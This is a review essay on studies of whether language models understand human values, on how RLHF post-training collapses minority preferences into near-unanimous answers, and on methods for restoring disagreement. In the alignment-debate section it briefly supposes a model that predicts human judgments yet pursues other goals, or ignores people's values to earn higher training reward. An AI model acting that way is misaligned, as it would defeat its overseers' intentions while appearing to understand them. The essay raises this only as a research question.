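Someone who understands a value can explain why a view expresses it. In *ValueDCG*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) called this "know why" and distinguished it from "know what", the ability to recognise the value. They tested recognition by showing a model a short text and asking whether the text expressed a value such as security. They tested explanation by giving the model the correct label and asking it to say why the label fits, change the text to express the opposite value, and argue against a different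 interpretation. GPT-4o graded the explanations.

The four Llama models recognised the values in 45% to 52% of the texts on average, while their explanations scored 67 to 72 out of 100. For security, the largest model labelled only 14% of the texts correctly, worse than guessing among the three labels, but its explanations scored 70. So a model can convincingly explain a value that it can't recognise in a text.

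The grading may also have been too generous. In one example that the researchers showed to human graders, someone tells their mother not to use cannabis while looking after a young child. The text's label links it to power. The explanation makes reasonable points about responsible parenting and the child's safety, but it doesn't answer the question because it never mentions power.

Zhang and colleagues treat a larger difference between the two scores as a sign of worse understanding, and conclude that understanding declines as models get bigger. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the largest model had higher average scores than the smallest on both parts, and a model that failed both completely would have a difference of zero. The study is more useful for showing that good reasons alone are weak evidence of understanding, which also applies to the reasons models give for their verdicts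 on dilemmas.

Understanding a norm includes knowing how people react when someone breaks it. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, collected 450 norm violations, such as taking credit for a colleague's work. For each one, at least three of 871 American participants said what family and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers would do about it, and what these people should do. Six models answered the same questions.

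People expected reactions to depend heavily on the relationship. They expected family and close friends to do nothing 22% of the time, acquaintances 38% and strangers 60%. They expected direct confrontation 35% of the time from family and close friends, but only 8% from strangers. The models predicted too much punishment, and their predictions got worse with social distance. They were less accurate about what people should do than about what people would do. When asked what should happen, the models tended to switch from gossip to verbal confrontation, whereas people still preferred restraint.

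GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro misjudged the reactions even though they rated the situations about as wrong and inappropriate as people did, so the errors were not just a failure to recognise how bad the behaviour was. The models also largely failed to predict that a person's family may feel ashamed or guilty about what that person did. Shame and guilt made up about 19% of the emotions that people expected from family and close friends, compared with 4% to 11% for the models. A model could score well on whether an act is acceptable without predicting these reactions correctly.

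The human answers are expectations, not records of what people did. Rai and colleagues note that people may themselves overestimate how often others punish, in which case the models would be even further from real behaviour. Three judgments per situation is also a small number when people disagree, so some of the models' apparent mistakes on individual cases may be defensible. The overall preference for punishment is more reliable because it appears across hundreds of situations.

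### Declared values and choices

A model that knows what people value may still make choices that don't fit those values. Huang and colleagues built their dilemmas from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote actions expressing each of Schwartz's ten value types. The researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 four-option questions, with each option expressing a different value. Models and people both completed the values questionnaire and chose actions, which gave each a profile of declared values and a profile of enacted values.

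The ten models, five American and five Chinese, made nearly identical choices, and their profiles of enacted values correlated with one another at 0.99 to 1.00. Correlations between the 47 people in the analysis ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the average human profile, so the models look almost perfectly human by that measure even though they show hardly any of the variety among people.

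Part of the contrast is noise. Each person answered about 107 dilemmas, so each value was an option about 43 times. If someone chooses a value 25% of the time when it is available, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. For a model that answered all 15,000 dilemmas, the standard error is about 0.6 points. A fairer comparison would give each model only 107 dilemmas. But the models' agreement with each other on thousands of dilemmas is striking, given that different companies trained them.

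The answer options may also have produced some of the agreement. In one dilemma, a separated father plans to take his three-year-old son to his new partner's house, although the mother says they had agreed to discuss such steps first. She can insist on being consulted, propose a meeting about their agreement, focus on how much the boy will enjoy the day, or remind the father of their family traditions. Proposing a meeting is sensible whatever one's values. If many questions have an option like this, people and models with quite different values will make similar choices on average.

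The same problem affects the study's main result, the gap between declared and enacted values. The correlation between the two profiles was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Huang and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to act on one's values. But if the best advice tends to express benevolence, someone who cares most about achievement may still choose that advice. With only ten values in each profile, the difference between 0.32 and 0.41 is far too small to show that models are less consistent than people. The gap therefore isn't evidence that models lack an understanding that people have.

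A second experiment tested recognition more directly by asking four models to choose the action that best reflected a given value. They were right 88.7% of the time on average, while two human experts averaged 91.3% on a sample of 50 questions. The four models did much better than the older Llama models had at recognising values, although their task was easier because the actions had been written to express particular values.

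When the models had to answer as a person who strongly holds the value, they chose the matching action less often. The drop was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 3.9 points on average and 6.6 for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this "role-play resistance". The drop could also be realistic, since even a very ambitious person doesn't always choose the most ambitious option.

All of these choices are still answers to a questionnaire. They had no consequences for the people or the models, so the study can't show how a model would act when it controls something important.

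### Does knowing human values solve part of alignment?

In 2023, Matthew Barnett started a dispute about what such results mean for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, had long argued that human values are too complex to write down as a goal for a machine. For example, a system told only to get someone's mother out of a burning building might throw her out of a window, because the instruction left out everything else the person cares about.

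Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made this part of the problem look easier. People could describe an outcome to it and get a judgment about as good as an ordinary person's, and it usually did what they meant rather than what they literally said. Developers could in principle use such judgments as the goal for another system. He argued that MIRI had treated specifying human values as one of the hard problems, alongside getting a system to pursue them, and should now be more optimistic. He did not claim that alignment was solved, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI never to understand people.

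Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that this misread the argument. He had always expected a very capable system to be able to predict what people approve of. The hard part, he said, was making the system pursue those things. The complexity of values mattered because it made the right goal a small target that training was unlikely to hit by chance. Other critics pointed out that a program could also get human judgments by phoning a random stranger and asking what is good, but that this wouldn't make a powerful system follow them.

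Barnett's supporters had two main answers. The first was that models learned to make these judgments well before they surpassed people at everything, so researchers can use them while building more powerful systems, for example by making a system reason in text that people can check. The second was that critics had no clear evidence that models predict human preferences without having any of their own. Supporters pointed out that training changes what models do, not just what they can describe, and that GPT-4 generally followed instructions.

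The tests of understanding are more relevant to Barnett's claim than to Yudkowsky's reply. If developers want to use a model's judgments as a goal, the judgments must be reliable on new questions and under different wordings, and a system that searches for highly rated outcomes may find the cases where they aren't. The errors on unfamiliar questions and the exaggerated support for punishment are therefore reasons for caution. However, Barnett's standard was an ordinary person's judgment, and people are also inconsistent and often wrong about each other.

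According to the reply, even perfect scores would not be enough, since a system could predict human judgments perfectly and still pursue something else. Testing for this requires observing what models do when ignoring people's values would help them complete a task or earn a higher reward in training.

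## Experiments on training and prompting: how dissent is lost and restored

Models first learn to predict text written by people on many sides of most disputes. Developers then tune them to follow instructions and please raters, a stage called post-training. Mathematical work and experiments both suggest that post-training can remove much of the disagreement from a model's answers, even when the raters disagreed with each other.

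### From a 60% majority to 98%

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual reward model is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

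P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. If 60% of raters prefer A, the scores fit the data when r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

A model trained only to maximise its score would always answer A, however small A's advantage. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model, multiplied by a number β. The best possible policy under this rule gives each answer y a probability proportional to

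π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is its probability in the starting model. The odds of A against B are then the starting odds multiplied by 1.5^(1/β). A model that starts at 50/50 picks A 60% of the time if β is 1. If β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model picks A 98% of the time.

Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The table shows how often a model that starts at 50/50 would pick A, to the nearest percent.

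| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. They point out that the result also depends on the starting model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, but the starting model picks it only 10% of the time. Training with a strong penalty (β = 1) largely preserves that bias, raising the figure to only 14%. A weak penalty (β = 0.1) raises it to 87%, which exaggerates the majority preference. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B, the starting model often strongly favoured one of two answers, possibly because longer answers have much lower probabilities.

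These formulas describe the end point of ideal training. Real training often stops earlier, and reward models make errors. Xiao and colleagues say a different β can partly correct those errors. The calculation also treats A and B as single answers, while a model can express the same opinion in thousands of ways. It is therefore better evidence that training pushes models towards near-unanimity than of how far a given model will go. The result does match the OpinionQA study, in which a tuned model typically put over 99% of the probability on one option.

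### Differences that the reward model can't see

A 60/40 split can mean that 60% of raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or that every rater is nearly indifferent and picks A slightly more often. The reward model gets the same data in both cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects ratings but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

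They prove that, with enough data and all pairs compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often each answer beats the others on average. This voting rule doesn't always favour the majority's first choice. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A but all of those with C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters prefer A. Training with a small β would then make the language model answer B almost every time.

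The rule also doesn't directly measure how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose other content is worth 1 point to each of 80 well-off students, and the grant information is worth 10 points to each of 20 poor ones. The grant information would do more good in total (200 points against 80) but lose the vote.

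The proposed remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that raters may be applying different standards. The method detected such a conflict in a real dataset where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness.

### Models before and after post-training

Researchers can test the theory by comparing a base model, which has had no post-training, with its tuned versions. In *SimBench*, base models matched human response distributions better on questions where people disagreed, while tuned models did better where people agreed. This fits the theory, but differences in confidence alone could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that base models contain more information about divided opinion. As with the Reddit dilemmas, always giving the majority answer leads to small errors on clear questions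 and large ones on divided questions, while a coin toss does the reverse.

A much larger comparison covers behavioural experiments instead of value surveys. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected the responses of 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, such as deciding whether a string of letters is an English word. They measured how much probability each model gave to the responses people chose. Base models gave those responses more probability than their tuned versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But across successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the effect of instruction tuning grew from 0.02 to 0.16.

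Binz and colleagues also checked whether the tuned models were simply too confident. If so, their most likely answers should have matched people's at least as often as the base models' did, but they matched less often. Post-training had therefore also changed which answer was most likely, and making answers more varied would not by itself correct that.

The direction of post-training's effect is less consistent on value surveys. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared the open model OLMo-2-7B at four stages of training. Post-training improved the model's match with the World Values Survey but worsened its match with two other datasets, including OpinionQA, before any statistical correction. The paper suggests that the tuning data may happen to fit the populations in the World Values Survey better. If so, the effect of post-training on a survey score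 depends on both what developers train the model to say and how strongly they train it.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) isolated the effect of one-sided training. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one end, then tested them on questions kept out of training, including all those about work and family.

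When trained directly on example answers, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all test questions. They also gradually lost the ability to take the other side when told to. They became worse at recognising which option expressed the other side, so most of the failures were not simply refusals to follow the instruction. Training with raters' preferences had similar effects, which grew as the penalty for diverging from the starting model weakened.

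Dierking and colleagues gave the fully trained Llama model a little extra training in matching options to values. Its recognition and its ability to take either side both rose from near zero to over 90%, but its default answers stayed mostly one-sided. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the format, because the two tasks had similar wording. Even so, the quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the knowledge hard to reach without erasing it.

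The experiment shows that defaulting to a narrow range of views and being unable to express others are separate problems, which researchers should test for separately. It doesn't measure how much dissent commercial models have lost, because real post-training combines many aims and few developers would train a model on only one side of a cultural dispute.

### Describing disagreement and producing it

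In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, which named the "knowledge-to-simulation gap", Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto compared three ways of getting a group's opinions from a model. They asked the model for the percentages, asked it for a string of 30 answers from different members of the group, or recorded the probability it gave to each option letter. The questions came from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people said how likely they were to read certain books. The table shows the mean distribution gap for four models from 2024 or earlier.

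| Model | Percentages | 30 answers | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not listed |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same share had a gap of 0.363, so the option probabilities were less accurate than a guess made with no knowledge of the group. Researchers who rely on these probabilities, as many did in early studies, can seriously underestimate what a model has learned.

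The difference between the first two columns is partly noise. Even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would have an average gap of 0.115. If this noise combines with other errors as independent errors do, it would raise GPT-4's gap from 0.229 to about 0.26, more than half the way to 0.278. For Opus, it would explain less than a third of the difference.

Meister and colleagues also told models how often a biased coin lands on heads and asked them to simulate a flip. Like GPT-4o in the test with a 70/30 split, the models could state the correct probabilities but didn't reproduce them in single answers. They did much better when they wrote out a sequence of 30 flips.

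Researchers can recover dissent that a model's single answers don't show by asking the model what share of people hold each view, then using a random number generator to draw answers in those proportions. If the model estimates 60% support and 40% opposition, 1,000 draws will produce about 600 supporters and 400 opponents. This restores disagreement on one question, but drawing each answer separately would lose the links between a person's answers to different questions.

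The drawn answers also can't be more accurate than the estimate, and the best gap in the table is only 38% smaller than the gap for equal shares. On the American questions, GPT-4 had an average gap of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed the percentages. That is slightly better than one person's guess, which makes the model a weak substitute for a survey.

### Changing the training goal

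Since the usual penalty is part of the problem, several teams have changed it. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a bonus for varied answers. In theory, the trained model then picks A 60% of the time when 60% of raters do, whatever its starting point. But the bonus also rewarded nonsense, and one output repeated the word "thank" hundreds of times, so they limited the bonus to answers to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability. On a measure of distance from the reward model's preferences, Llama-2-7B then scored 1.57, compared with 2.23 under standard training, and the smaller OPT-1.3B scored 0.68, compared with 1.16. The reward model itself may not represent people's preferences accurately.

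Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, one that controls variety and one that keeps the model close to its starting point. Developers can then increase variety without also holding the model closer to that starting point. In their tests, the setting that should reproduce the raters' shares made answers too varied and lowered their quality, so they found a compromise between this setting and standard training more useful.

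Dierking and colleagues' method requires developers to set a target for how often each view should appear. The method then pulls the model towards that target without changing how it chooses among answers that express the same view. For example, if standard training would produce a 98/2 split and the target is 60/40, weighting the two equally leads to a split of about 90/10. In two preliminary trials, the method moved a model's opinions on one cultural dimension closer to the target while ordinary rewards shaped its opinions on another.

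### Adding human answers

Another approach is to train models directly on survey answers, as Suh and colleagues did in 2025. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) cites their work when noting that such models can predict response distributions well on familiar tasks but do less well on new questions. Results for new experiments can be better. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Kolluri and colleagues, who trained two open models on 2.9 million responses from over 400,000 participants. The models' errors on unseen experiments were 26% and 30% smaller than GPT-4o's.

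Choi and colleagues tested how well a model trained on a small pilot survey can predict other people's answers. They used a 2020 South Korean survey in which 1,466 people judged the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 74 respondents and had it predict the answers of the other 1,392 from traits such as age, education and political orientation. They scored each person by how much more accurate he or she rated the true claims than the false ones. The table compares the model's predictions with these scores.

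| Method | Wasserstein distance | Correlation with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, all claims at once | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt only, one claim at a time | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Prompt with five pilot respondents, all claims at once | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Trained on the pilot, writes its answers | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Trained on the pilot, separate output for each option | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The two trained versions used the same pilot data but got very different results. The better one used a small added network to assign a probability to each option, instead of writing its answers as text.

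The successful version predicted individuals only modestly well, and its accuracy varied between demographic groups. The main comparison didn't include an ordinary statistical model fitted to the same 74 people, so it doesn't show that a language model was necessary. Because the survey asked about factual claims, the result may not carry over to values.

A pilot can also correct a simulation's averages without further training. The researcher measures how far the model's predictions for the pilot respondents are from their real answers, and adjusts the predictions for everyone else accordingly. For the worst prompt, this moved the average rating of the false claims from 1.77 to 2.12, closer to the true 2.04. But for a better prompt, it moved the average from 2.01 to 2.12, further from the true value. With only 74 people, the errors in the pilot can be larger than the errors in the model.

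### Widening the spread

Abels and colleagues built personas from real people's answers to the World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, then had models answer other questions from the survey as those people. They tested ten countries, nine of them at the edges of the map. In most combinations of model and country, these personas predicted national averages better than personas based on demographic traits or a country's name, especially for countries such as Ghana. But the simulated answers still varied much less than real ones.

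Raising the temperature spreads the answers out but can also move their average. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1, 4, 15, 60 and 20% to the options on a five-point scale, for an average answer of 3.94. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to total 100%. The standard deviation rises from 0.77 to 1.10, but the average falls to 3.66.

To prevent this, Abels and colleagues multiply each option's probability by a further factor that rises or falls steadily along the scale:

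qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × e^(b·k),

where pₖ is the original probability of option k, T is the temperature, and b is the value that restores the original average. In the example, b is about 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.99, so most of the added spread remains. They chose the temperature for each question using human answers to the other questions. The spread of the simulated answers then came much closer to the human one.

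This calibration doesn't correct errors in the average, so it can't help with yes-or-no questions, where the average completely determines the shares. A model that wrongly estimates 98% support would still estimate 98% afterwards. The personas also require detailed survey data from the country, so the method can extend an existing survey to new questions but can't replace the original survey.

### Prompts that help individuals but not the total

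Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than any of these methods. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* tested six prompts by having three models predict two vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans. The prompts differed in where they mentioned the person's party and in whether they used casual sentences or a formal list. The study measured agreement with individuals using weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses.

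Agreement with individuals rose in 23 of 24 comparisons between prompts, although only seven of the increases were clear after correction for multiple tests. The match with the overall distribution changed clearly in 17 comparisons, improving in 15 and worsening in two, so conflict between the two measures was uncommon. Both conflicts were for Claude Sonnet 4.6, on confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety. The formal prompt raised its agreement with individuals by 0.05 to 0.08 but increased the Wasserstein distance from the real distribution by almost 0.04.

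With the original prompt, the models made very different errors about dissent. In the survey, 70% of respondents agreed that vaccines are safe, 26% were neutral and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that all 340 people would agree, while Claude predicted that 34% would disagree, over eight times the real share. A fix that only adds dissent would improve GPT-5.4-mini's predictions and worsen Claude's. All three models also predicted far too few neutral answers (5% at most), which is a separate error from predicting too little disagreement.

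### Raters who never see the alternative

Lost variety can also affect the next round of training. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models with 15,000 people from representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The prompts were everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel. People chose between four answers, some written to express opposite values. For someone coping with a loss, for instance, one answer might offer religious comfort and another secular advice.

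People's choices varied widely within every country. The English answers of all 21 models leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expression values, where only 41% of the human scores fell. Some of the variation among people is probably noise, since each person answered only about 14 relevant prompts, split between two dimensions. But chance can't explain why all the models leaned the same way.

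To collect preferences for training, developers usually have a model write several answers and ask people to pick one. Only 15% of sets of four answers included at least one that expressed traditional values. Raters who would have preferred such an answer could rarely choose one, so the next model couldn't learn much from their ratings about what they wanted, and adding more raters wouldn't solve this.

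When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for four answers "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. The models could evidently write such answers already. Training on the more varied sets made it easier to move models towards any of the four kinds of values, and varied sets from one model worked better than ordinary answers from all 21. The team used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries.

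### Minority views in summaries

Governments and citizens' assemblies may use AI to summarise thousands of public comments, and a view left out of the summary might never reach the people making the decision. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task. To look more closely at minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans.

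Summaries represented the self-described minorities less well, by up to 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The researchers also used software to identify unusually worded or unusual opinions, and found average differences of 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

These differences are small, and they come from an automated judge whose scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48. Participants who described themselves as a minority were also not always unusual; one was unsure what tariffs would do, as many others were. Fewer than one in ten people belonged to both kinds of minority, so the study covers two loosely related problems.

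A short summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support says less about rare ones. Whether that is a fault depends on what the summary is for. An official needs the proportions to judge how popular a tariff is. But someone drafting the policy may learn more from one unusual objection than from the 500th repetition of a common argument.

### Three ways to represent disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways people might want a model to handle disagreement among them. It could show all reasonable views in one answer (Overton pluralism), adopt a particular view on request (steerable pluralism), or give each view as often as a population does (distributional pluralism).

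A model can do one of these well and fail at the others. If 60% of a population holds view A and 40% holds view B, a model that answers A to 60% of users and B to the rest matches the population, but each user sees only one side. If the model always explains both sides, every user sees the disagreement but may not learn which view is more common. The fine-tuned Llama model that had regained its ability to take either side still had a one-sided default.

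Matching the share of people who give each answer is the right goal for simulated survey respondents, but often a poor one for an assistant. A health assistant that matched the vaccine survey would call vaccines unsafe in about one of every 25 answers. Even on questions of values, a model that picks its position at random is little help to someone asking for advice. Dierking and colleagues suggest matching shares across many different requests, so that a model wouldn't have to change its position when someone repeats a question.

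A majority default is the best single guess about an unknown user, and it can also filter out careless ratings. In one widely used preference dataset, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. Post-training is also meant to make bad answers rare, including some that a minority of raters might like. A default does limited harm if users can easily override it, as when someone tells an assistant that they are vegan and it stops suggesting recipes with meat.

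One argument against these defaults is that 60% support doesn't justify giving an answer 98% of the time. Someone who reads the same view in nearly every answer could reasonably conclude that hardly anyone disagrees, and Slocum and colleagues warn that this may strengthen dominant opinions at the expense of minority ones. A vote among raters also doesn't account for how much is at stake for the people who lose it, as in the Pell Grant example. The users whom a default serves worst may not know to ask for another answer, and the training that creates the default can make it harder to override.

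We think a majority default is reasonable when a user needs one answer, a mismatch does little harm and the model adapts readily to what the user says. It is much harder to defend for contested moral and political questions, where a model can usually describe the main positions in a few sentences. The majority view among raters may also differ from the majority view among the public. If most raters are young graduates, a default based on their ratings could be a view that most people reject.
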